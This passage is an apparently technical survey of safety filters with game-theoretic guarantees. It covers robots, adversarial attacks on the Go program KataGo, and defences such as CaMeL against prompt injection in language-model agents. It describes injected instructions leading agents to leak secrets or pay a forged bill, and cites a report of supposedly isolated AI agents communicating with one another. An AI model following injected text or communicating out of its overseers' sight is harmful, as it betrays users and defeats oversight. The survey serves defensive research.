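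All three networks change during training, and each learns from the other two, which can prevent them from settling. Suppose the controller wants to raise the product u·d and the opponent wants to lower it. The controller's best choice is u = 0, because the product is then zero whatever the opponent does. But if both players repeatedly take small steps that improve their own immediate result, u and d circle around zero and move further from it. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from zero grows by 64% in 100 steps. If the opponent instead found its best reply after every step, d would always have the opposite sign to u, and the controller's steps would shrink u toward zero.

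Oh and colleagues therefore update the disturbance policy faster than the controller, so that it stays close to a best reply to the controller. Wang, Hu and colleagues had proved that this kind of training converges to a local equilibrium, which small changes to the policies can't improve, so a very different disturbance policy might still beat the controller.

### A robust barrier for a four-legged robot

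The simplest safety filter leaves the robot's task controller alone until the value is about to become negative, and then switches to a fallback controller. This is a bad moment to rely on a learned value, because a small error can change its sign. Oh and colleagues make their filter act earlier by using a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. The filter accepts an action u if

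min_d Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β(r) might be 0.9·r. A robot with a value of 10 centimetres could then lose at most 1 centimetre in the next step. Among the acceptable actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the task controller proposed.

Oh and colleagues proved that, if V and Q are exact, this works from every state in which some controller could guarantee safety. Such a state always has an acceptable action, and after the robot takes it, the next state has one too. The proof doesn't extend to learned approximations.

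Searching for the worst d at every step would also take too long, so the filter uses the single d that the disturbance policy suggests. The true minimum may be lower, so this shortcut can only make an action look safer than it is. To reduce this error, Oh and colleagues trained the disturbance policy against controllers saved at many stages of several training runs. They show that if the disturbance policy is locally optimal, an action that passes against it also passes against slightly altered versions of that policy, but this result does not cover opponents whose strategies differ more.

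Oh and colleagues first tested the method on a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. At that angle, gravity accelerates it outwards at 8.7 radians per second squared. The motor can push back at up to 10 and the disturbance adds at most 0.5, so the motor can only just hold it. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, they could also solve the game on a grid, and the learned safe set nearly matched the exact one. They then froze the filtered controller and numerically computed the most harmful disturbance against it. This was a stronger test than using a trained opponent, which might have missed that disturbance. All 20 runs that started near the edge of the safe set stayed safe.

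The experiments with a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, had to rely on a trained opponent. The opponent could push the torso at any point and in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons. The robot failed if any corner of its torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. It stayed safe in 16% of runs without a filter, in 38% with the filter that switches at the last moment, and in all 50 runs with the barrier filter.

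Even against this one opponent, 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also favoured the barrier filter, because the filter predicted attacks using the same disturbance policy that attacked the robot. Another opponent could push in ways that the filter doesn't predict.

### Learning backwards from the final moment

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the training targets from shifting as the networks learn. The method starts at the end of the game, where the value is the margin and doesn't have to be learned. It trains networks for a short window of time before the end and freezes them. The frozen networks provide fixed targets for the window before that, and the process repeats back to the start.

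The method also avoids training the two players against each other. If the controls and disturbances enter the equations of motion as separate linear terms, the best action in continuous time is always an extreme one, such as full thrust or none. For each control and disturbance, the program compares the value of the next state at the two extremes and records the better choice for that player, which takes 12 evaluations per state with four controls and two disturbances. The players' networks then learn to imitate these choices. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, instead trained a network to satisfy the continuous-time equation, and so needed accurate slopes of the value function.

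Extreme actions are not always the best ones when time advances in steps. If the drone in the corridor couldn't hover, for example, no cell would be safe. From cell −1, it would have to move to cell −2, where a gust could push it into the wall, or to cell 0, where a gust could push it towards the fan. With shorter steps, the drone could imitate hovering by moving back and forth. Feng and colleagues prove that restricting a system without an opponent to extreme actions makes the computed values too cautious, never too optimistic. When there is an opponent, limiting the opponent to extreme actions could make the values too optimistic.

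In one test, two cars have to pass each other on a road narrowed by a broken-down vehicle, so one must give way early. The cars reached their goals in 99.7% of 100,000 runs, compared with 2.5% for a successor of DeepReach and 3.5% for an earlier reinforcement learning method. Shorter time steps did not always raise the success rate. With steps of 0.025 seconds, it fell to 82%. Feng and colleagues attribute this drop partly to learning errors that build up over more steps.

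In another test, a quadrotor must fly through a gate without exceeding its speed limits. The learned controller succeeded from only 4.8% of the starting states, mostly because gravity makes failure unavoidable from the others. ISAACS, as Feng and colleagues set it up, classified 68% of the states as safe, but its controller succeeded from none of them. These tests mainly measure how well each method learns the value function. In separate games between two opponents, Feng and colleagues find that their method is on par with grid solvers when time steps are short.

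They also trained a filter for racing cars whose main input is an image of the track with more than 16,000 pixels. During training, the opponent could make the car drift sideways and weaken its controls. In simulation, the filter prevented every collision in 50 trials of 40 seconds each, while the unfiltered controller collided in about half. A physical model car using the filter then completed 10 laps without a collision on a track not used in training. Without the filter, it crashed three times on its first lap.

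### Go programs and the opponents they never met

The board game Go allows a cleaner test of trained controllers. The rules are exact, each player can make only legal moves, both see the whole board, and neither has to react within seconds. Go therefore meets all the assumptions of the aircraft proof. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that plays far better than the best humans, learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did.

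Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect its weights. One attacker, trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

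The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to defend, and then captures the whole ring. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

An attacker's win rate is only a lower bound on how vulnerable a program is. If one attacker wins 72% of its games, another might win more, and an unknown attacker might win even if every known one loses. The same is true of a trained disturbance policy. For example, if the opponent in the corridor never learned that the fan can push the drone two cells, the critic would give cell 1 a value of 1 instead of −1, and no test against that opponent would reveal the error.

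KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by adding positions from it to the program's training, and the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against these networks and tested two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type of network was causing the weakness.

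| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

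Attackers beat all the defences. The May 2024 network, the latest one attacked, lost most of its games even though it examined about 1,000 times as many positions as it needs for superhuman play. Most of the new attackers used variations of the ring attack, which look much alike to human players. The attacker that won 91% instead tricked KataGo into giving away two stones, then relied on the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing.

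More search made most attacks less effective. The attacker with an 81% win rate against the nine-round defender won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports a similar decline in the win rate against the December 2023 network, from 65% at 4,096 positions to 27% at 65,536. But the attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games at that level of search, after training with about a quarter of the defender's computing power.

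Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, so training against more attacks might eventually make the program robust. That still wouldn't show that no other attack exists. They suspect that self-play is part of the problem, since a program that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

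Go differs from collision avoidance in ways that could favour a robot's controller. A robot's filter only has to avoid a set of failures, not win, and it can often do this with a large margin. The aircraft game also has a winning strategy that can be written in two lines. But KataGo's losses show that strong average play and training against an improving opponent don't provide a worst-case guarantee, even when every assumption about the game is true.

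### Error bounds and certificates from samples

A learned value function could support a guarantee if we knew how large its errors could be. If the learned value is never more than e above the true one, every state with a learned value of at least e is safe. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a margin of this kind, accepting an action only if the critic's score for it is at least a small positive number. The paper has no proof that the critic's errors stay below that number.

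One way to obtain a bound is to measure how badly the learned function violates the discounted version of the Isaacs equation. Let r be the largest violation in any state and e the largest error. Each error is at most r plus γ times an error at a later state, so e ≤ r + γ·e, which gives

e ≤ r / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a violation of 1 centimetre allows an error of up to 1 metre. The bound also depends on the largest violation in any state, but training measures only the average over the states it visited.

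The learned function V can be inaccurate and still be useful in a proof, as long as V ≥ 0 is an invariant that excludes every failure, like the safe region in the aircraft proof. But checking this for all states and disturbances requires a mathematical description of the motion and networks small enough for verification tools. A simulator of a 36-dimensional robot doesn't provide that description, because it computes only one next state at a time.

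Random sampling works with any simulator. Suppose a tester randomly draws N starting states from the set that the critic classifies as safe and runs the controller from each. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 0.99ᴺ. About 2,300 successful runs reduce this chance to below one in 10 billion. If some runs fail, the tester can raise the threshold until the remaining set passes, or allow a few failures and draw more samples.

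Feng and colleagues used a method of this kind to certify a failure rate of at most 1%, with the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. For the quadrotor, their learned value function marked 3.73% of the states as safe, and they could certify 3.65%. They couldn't certify any part of the safe sets that the two older methods had learned. For the two cars, they certified every state in the region of interest. Of the 100,000 runs there, 286 had failed, which is within the 1,000 that a 1% failure rate allows.

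Such a certificate is weaker than the aircraft theorem. It describes the average over randomly drawn states, while an attacker may be able to steer the system into the bad 1%. It also covers only the disturbances that occurred in the sampled runs. If a trained policy produced them, the certificate bounds the failure rate only against that policy. Bak and Tran's backward search found collisions in collision avoidance networks that would easily pass such a test.

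Oh and colleagues also mention checking actions while the robot runs. Before the robot takes an action, a fast simulator tests what would happen if the fallback controller took over afterward against the learned disturbance. This catches errors in the critic before the robot acts on them, but it doesn't catch weaknesses in the disturbance policy, because the simulation uses that same policy.

### Games inside a learned world model

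All of these methods need a simulator or equations, and a limit on how strong the disturbance can be. Some tasks have neither. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, whether the egg lands the right way up depends on its weight and on how much oil is on the spatula. The robot sees only camera images, and nobody has written down equations for this task or a limit on the amount of oil.

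A world model is a network trained on recorded runs. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts a probability distribution f over the next latent state for each action. A latent safety filter solves the safety game in this compressed space. Earlier filters used the average predicted outcome, so they could overlook a rare but plausible accident.

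Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, add an opponent that changes the model's predictions. Their method, called LUCID, solves

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a min_{f′ ∈ F} E[V(z′)] }

where ℓ is a learned safety margin, a is the robot's action, and E is the average over next states z′ drawn from f′. The opponent can replace the prediction f with any distribution f′ in a set F. It therefore picks a distribution rather than a single outcome, and a bad outcome with low probability may have little effect on the average.

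The size of F corresponds to the limit c on the intruder's acceleration, but LUCID estimates it from data. Seo and Bajcsy set aside some recorded runs and measure how far the model's prediction was from what happened at each step. They take the largest error in each run and choose a limit that covers, say, 99% of the runs. With this technique, called conformal prediction, a new run from the same population as the recorded ones has at least a 99% probability of staying within the limit at every step. A second limit excludes latent states unlike any in the training data, since an opponent could otherwise win by making the model predict impossible events.

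They tested LUCID on a simulated car that must avoid a circular obstacle and sees only images. In one version, the opponent can reverse the steering at any moment, as in the game x′ = u·d, so driving straight on can be safer than turning. In another, it can push the car sideways or lengthwise at up to 0.3 metres per second. The true safe set of such a simple car is known, which shows how much depends on the size of F. These are the results for the pushes:

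| Set of disturbances | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the estimated limit | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Estimated limit | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the estimated limit | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Estimated limit, impossible states allowed | 0.0% | 75.9% |

Even with the estimated limit, the filter rates one unsafe state in 15 as safe. In closed-loop tests with pushes, the car failed in 2.1% of runs with this filter, 21.8% with a filter that used average predictions, and 3.4% with one that used the worst of ten random predictions. The worst-of-ten filter did less well in a harder task, in which a robot arm slides one block onto another and the blocks' weight and friction vary. One task policy failed in 54% of runs without a filter, 50% with the worst-of-ten filter, and 19% with LUCID.

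Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations of the block task, each under 20 combinations of weight and friction. Only 10 of the demonstrations avoided failure in all 20 without a filter, compared with 77 with LUCID. However, the share of runs that completed the task barely changed, from 33% to 34%, so runs in which LUCID prevented failure often still didn't complete the task. With a real robot arm serving eggs, LUCID cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

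Related filters replace other parts of the game with learned ones. Tabbara and colleagues train a single critic that takes the safety requirement as a written instruction, such as which objects the robot must not disturb. The critic reduced violations but generalized only partially to instructions it had not seen in training. They also tested whether vision-language models could judge from images when a failure has occurred, which would make the definition of failure an estimate too. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained one filter on four two-armed robots and used it on a fifth, where it reduced collisions without further training but did not rule them out.

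The 99% in LUCID's calibration applies to the recorded runs, but the opponent benefits from departing from them. It searches for sequences of events that are individually plausible but rare in combination, and Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the coverage guarantee may weaken as it does so. The opponent can also overstep the limits on F, because training enforces them only through penalties. It may also be too weak, since training may not find the worst opponent in F, and no opponent can use an event that the world model never learned to represent. For example, if an egg never stuck to the spatula in the recorded runs, the filter will not prepare for that event.

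## Agents that act through software and language

An agent built on a language model carries out a task by repeatedly choosing a tool call, such as opening an email or making a payment, and reading the result. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. If an attacker has hidden instructions in an email, the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker plays the same part as the intruder in the aircraft game. An email account has no equations of motion, but this is a small obstacle because a game doesn't need differential equations.

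### What the agent's game consists of

The aircraft proof needs a state, a list of actions for each player, a law of change and a set of failures. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines these for agents that use language models, but doesn't include an opponent.

For an agent that shops online, the state includes the contents of the cart and the user's bank balance, but the agent sees only a text version of the page. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has a much larger state. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls it effectively unbounded, because application data, window layout and individual pixels can all vary. A proof can still use a short summary of the state, as long as the summary contains every fact the safety rule depends on.

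The agent's actions are strings of text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different strings of 100 tokens, but the surrounding software acts only on valid tool calls. A call that sends an email is easier to judge than one that clicks the mouse, because the email call names its recipient, while a click may log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

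In a prompt injection game, the opponent is the attacker, who acts by writing text. In the aircraft game, the number c limits the intruder's acceleration, but nobody knows how to set a similar limit on how persuasive a text can be. The cautious assumption is that a text can make the model propose any tool call.

The law of change is simpler for software agents than for aircraft. A payment either goes through or it doesn't, so a list of what each tool call does in each state can replace the differential equations, though someone still has to make sure the list is correct.

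Some failures are also easy to define. For the shopping agent, Pandya and colleagues use the budget minus the cart total as the safety margin, but there is no such formula for "don't harm the user."

### A small game about a secret

Suppose an agent can fetch a secret, read untrusted text, send a message or stop. The state consists of whether the agent holds the secret and whether it has read untrusted text. The agent chooses its own actions until it reads untrusted text, after which the opponent, who wrote the text, chooses them. The agent fails if the secret goes to someone the user didn't choose. Only the opponent would send it to such a person, so any message the agent sends before reading untrusted text is harmless.

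Working backwards from failure identifies the losing states. A state is losing if it is the opponent's turn and at least one action leads to a losing state, or if it is the agent's turn and every action does.

| State | Who chooses the next action | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Agent | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Secret only | Agent | Safe | Safe | Safe |
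| Untrusted text only | Opponent | Safe | Safe | Losing |
| Both | Opponent | Safe | Losing | Losing |
| Secret sent out | Nobody | Losing | Losing | Losing |

In the first round, the state with both the secret and untrusted text becomes losing because the opponent can send the secret. In the second, the state with untrusted text alone becomes losing because the opponent can fetch the secret and then send it. A third round changes nothing, since the agent can stop in the remaining two states. This is the same calculation as for the drone in its seven cells, except that each state has one of two values instead of a range of margins.

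The safe rule is therefore never to read untrusted text, which would make the agent useless for answering email. Adding a safety filter between the model and the tools gives the first player a choice in every state, because the filter can inspect each tool call and refuse it, and the text can't influence the filter. If the filter can refuse any call, it can keep the agent safe from all four starting states by refusing to send messages when the agent holds the secret and has read untrusted text. This rule is a control envelope because it permits everything else.

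The filter may be unable to refuse messages, for example because the agent needs a tool that always contacts outside servers. The state where the agent has both the secret and untrusted text is then losing again. The state with untrusted text alone is not, because the filter can still block the agent from fetching the secret. The agent may therefore hold the secret or read untrusted text, but never both.

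"The agent doesn't have both" is an invariant, so the guarantee holds for any number of turns, whatever the language model proposes. It therefore doesn't depend on the model's size, whereas the tools in the 2026 verification competition handled only networks with up to a thousand units.

The calculation always ends, because each round either adds a losing state or is the last. But the number of states doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, reaching about a million for 20 facts and a trillion for 40. The facts must also be correct. If the software treats a file as trusted even though a stranger has written in it, the filter will allow calls it should refuse.

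Tracking two facts about a whole agent is also crude, since a single email from a stranger would restrict everything the agent does afterwards. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) attaches these facts to each value instead. A value can be secret, untrusted, both or neither, and a result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. A summary that combines the user's bank balance with a stranger's email is therefore both secret and untrusted, while the user's calendar keeps its own label.

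### CaMeL and the separation of planning from reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining which actions an agent takes. It uses two language models. The planner receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the whole task. The reader processes untrusted text and returns values such as dates or addresses, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the planner's program.

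*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to tell Bob about a meeting. The plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, have the reader extract Bob's email address, and send him a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step, because the planner never sees the post, but may still influence which address the reader returns. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before each tool call. One policy might require the recipient's address to come from the user.

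The opponent in this game chooses values instead of actions. It may also influence which branch of the plan the interpreter takes. For example, if the plan is to pay an invoice only when it is overdue, untrusted text can affect whether the payment happens, but it can't add a second one.

CaMeL enforces these limits by construction, but Garby and colleagues point out that no theorem shows that its interpreter tracks every influence correctly, and they found gaps in the tracking. FIDES, a related design, has a theorem, but only for one fixed sequence of planning and tool use. Garby and colleagues created a small programming language for agents and proved a theorem about every program in it, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and it covers the same interpreter that runs the agents.

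Their theorem concerns noninterference. Suppose a program runs twice with the same trusted inputs but different untrusted text. Noninterference means that the trusted parts of the result don't depend on the text. Language models are random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the possible results, and it allows the text to affect whether the program finishes. If μ and ν are the probabilities in the two cases, then

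Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν))/2

Here Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all trusted results, and div is the probability that the program never finishes. If the program always finishes, Δ is zero. If it fails to finish 2% of the time with one text and 4% with the other, Δ is at most 3%.

This worst-case claim covers every text the opponent could write, and it does not depend on how well the language model resists manipulation. It does require developers to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. It also treats the tools and their data as part of the program, although a real bank is outside it.

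Some tasks can't be done under strict noninterference, such as paying a bill whose details are in an untrusted file. To allow them, the plan can explicitly mark a value as trusted, which weakens the guarantee for that value. In 1,296 test runs under attack, two attacks succeeded against the agent that Garby and colleagues built. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had written the file to contain a false bill, which labels can't distinguish from a genuine one.

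Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before any tool runs. Their program turns the plan into a finite list of states and possible steps, and a model checker then tests rules such as

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "in every state on every path". The plan for messaging Bob has five states and breaks this rule in the fourth, where it uses an address from the reader. The model checker returns the path that leads there, and the planner tries to write a better plan. Checking one plan is like verifying one network, while the repeated attempts are a search for a winning strategy. The program allows loops to repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

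It can express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues examined. Most of the other six depend on facts that are unknown in advance, such as who will have access to a shared file. It can also check rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens. CaMeL can't naturally express this rule, because no single tool call breaks it.

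### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, office work, travel and Slack messaging. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 as the language model, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without checks and 18 with them. Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 36 runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules. Because there were only 16 different tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by around 20 percentage points or more in either direction.

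Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In another 17, both CaMeL and their own check blocked the plan, although nobody was attacking the agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 tasks, but that none of 629 attacks succeeded.

The number of tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on the planner model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier results in which CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini. Stronger models generally lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested it in teams of agents that handle industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest,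 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These agents had no policies to check, so the loss came from separating the planner from tool outputs, which means it has to write code for an output it can't see.

This is hardest when the agent's next step depends on what it finds. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a score of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, another benchmark, and attributes the score to tasks that go beyond the user's first request.

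Agents that operate a screen face the same difficulty at every click. Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare for many situations, such as a cookie banner that may or may not appear. The average plan had 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. Policies are also harder to write for a screen, because a rule about recipients can't be applied when the only action is a click.

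### Safety filters from control theory

CaMeL restricts what untrusted text can influence, but a plan that nobody has tampered with can still bankrupt its user. Pandya and colleagues deal with consequences instead. Their value function satisfies

V(z) = max_a min{ ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)] }

where z is the agent's internal summary of what it has seen and done, a is its next action, ℓ(s′) is the safety margin in the next state, and E is an average over what might happen next. In the Isaacs equation, a minimum over the opponent's actions stands in place of this average.

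The difference between the average and the worst case matters when an agent reads untrusted text. Suppose one web page in 100 contains instructions that lead to certain failure. If the value is −1 after reading such a page and 1 after any other, the average is 0.98, and the filter lets the agent read. That is reasonable if harmful pages turn up at random, but if an attacker can choose the page, the filter should use the worst-case value of −1.

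Their shopping test shows why a filter has to look more than one step ahead. The cart must cost no more than $50 at checkout, and the agent can remove only a limited number of items before then. With k removals left, the agent can still succeed exactly when removing the k most expensive items would bring the total within the budget. If the cart holds items at $30, $25, $20, $10 and $5 and the agent has two removals left, removing the $5 item looks like progress because it lowers the total from $90 to $85. But the agent can then remove only one more item, and even removing the $30 item leaves a total of $55.

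Pandya and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters to estimate the value and suggest replacements for unsafe actions. The trained model kept the cart within the budget from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without this training.

They also tested it on a simulated car that receives its surroundings as text. Refusing to act doesn't prevent a crash here, because the car keeps moving. The trained filter brought the car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%, compared with a 13.2% failure rate for a filter with direct access to the car's true position. The text-based filter's main weakness was overconfidence, as it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback couldn't recover. Training it also required a simulator that reports real consequences, which many tasks don't have.

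Other filters act on a language model's text through its hidden state, the numbers it computes before producing each token. They resemble latent safety filters for robots, but use a trained classifier to define failure. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) estimates whether the model will go on to generate text that the classifier would label harmful. *BarrierSteer* (2026) pushes the hidden state away from regions associated with harmful text, using the difference between successive hidden states to approximate its dynamics.

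In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further and derive a guaranteed minimum distance from the classifier's boundary. The guarantee holds under stated mathematical conditions, and they illustrate it in simulations of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This distance offers no protection if the classifier mistakes a harmful text for a harmless one.

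*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives a bound on the risk of irreversible harm that comes closer to the aircraft theorem. It uses an agent's logs to estimate how the agent's surroundings respond to tool calls, and allows for the worst case within the statistical uncertainty. The bound holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every controller whose actions pass a safety filter. One such filter, built from a scripted agent's logs, was tested on that agent and three language models.

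Logs give weaker assurance for long tasks. If they establish only that each tool use carries a risk below 0.3%, a task with 50 tool uses could still carry a risk of 14%.

These approaches differ in how much of their safety has a proof behind it:

| Work | What has a proof | What has only tests behind it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No formal theorem | Resistance to attacks |
| Garby and colleagues | Untrusted text can't influence trusted results, except through values that the plan marks as trusted | Performance on tasks |
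| Nikolaou and colleagues | Each accepted plan follows the chosen rules in the finite model | Turning user requests into rules |
| Pandya and colleagues | Nothing about the trained filter | Success and failure rates |
| Risk bound from logs | An upper limit on the risk, at a chosen level of confidence | Use with three language models |
| Singh and colleagues | A minimum distance from the classifier's boundary, under stated conditions | Behaviour of a small transformer |

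### Guaranteed Safe AI and the problem of modelling the world

The strongest proofs about agents so far concern narrow rules, such as which data may influence a payment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that could do serious damage. They argue that testing alone can't provide it, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds.

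Their proposal has three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound on the risk. The aircraft theorem fits this scheme. Its world model is the equations of motion and the limits on the intruder, its specification is the absence of near mid-air collisions, and its verifier is KeYmaera X.

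Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that a world model can instead include a range of possible behaviours for each person, all of which the verifier must check. Like the intruder, the people in such a model serve as opponents.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for an adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues raise it themselves and give several replies. One is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

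(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but it requires a very accurate model. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% needs an error rate of one in 100,000, and someone has to justify that figure for situations nobody has seen.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But the system's knowledge may not be in a form that people can inspect or a verifier can use. An attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might follow.

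Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them for a useful guarantee.

Defining harm is a separate problem. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on the listener's health, finances and plans, so a precise definition would need a very detailed world model. Requiring the chatbot to avoid advice it believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. For instance, a shopping agent that must keep the user's bank balance high could do so by never paying the rent.

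Narrow properties avoid much of this difficulty because they don't require a general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. A program translated from one language to another can also come with a proof that it behaves as before. These guarantees still depend on the hardware working as specified, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

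Work since 2024 has advanced mainly in this narrower area. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the work of writing proofs, and by 2026 GPT-5 could prove theorems about hybrid games in KeYmaera X. Garby and colleagues proved a theorem that holds for every possible untrusted text, so they avoided modelling most of the agent's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications that hold in all possible worlds at the top of their scale for world models. Noninterference comes close to that standard for text, but it doesn't cover an agent that makes a foolish payment on its user's own instructions.

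### Actions missing from the model

A model can also be wrong because it leaves out something an agent can do. Suppose one agent holds the secret, another has read untrusted text, and each follows the rule of never having both. If the model has no action for messages between them, the backward calculation rates both agents as safe.

In reality, the opponent could use the second agent to send text to the first. The first agent would then have both, which is a losing state if the filter can't refuse messages. Once the game includes this action, the calculation counts the pair's starting state as losing too. The fix is to treat messages from the other agent as untrusted text, but nobody will make it without knowing that the agents can communicate, and a proof checker can't discover this from a model that omits it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*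 (2026) documents a case in which supposedly isolated AI agents at OpenAI communicated with one another.

Even communication that developers know about can undo a guarantee. In a team of agents, one agent's output often becomes another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, if any tool returns untrusted data, that data will influence which actions the team takes for some requests, even if each agent is protected separately.

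They therefore changed how the agents communicate. Each message has separate parts for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. The labels also stay with the data as it moves from one agent to the next. They argue that this design prevents untrusted text from adding actions to the team's overall plan.

In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the new messages. On the maintenance tasks, the change lowered the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

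Software has one advantage over aircraft when an agent can act only through an interpreter. The designers can list the permitted tools and block everything else, so they don't have to guess which actions the agent can take. The list is complete only if the tools have no effects the designers overlooked and the agent has no other way to reach the outside world.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the model's assumptions while the system is running. In their example of a self-driving car, a monitor watches for conditions that the model doesn't cover and hands control to a simpler backup system, which has to satisfy a smaller set of safety rules. A similar monitor for software agents could cut off their access to tools if it detected traffic between agents that the model treats as isolated, but it would have to be watching the channel they used.
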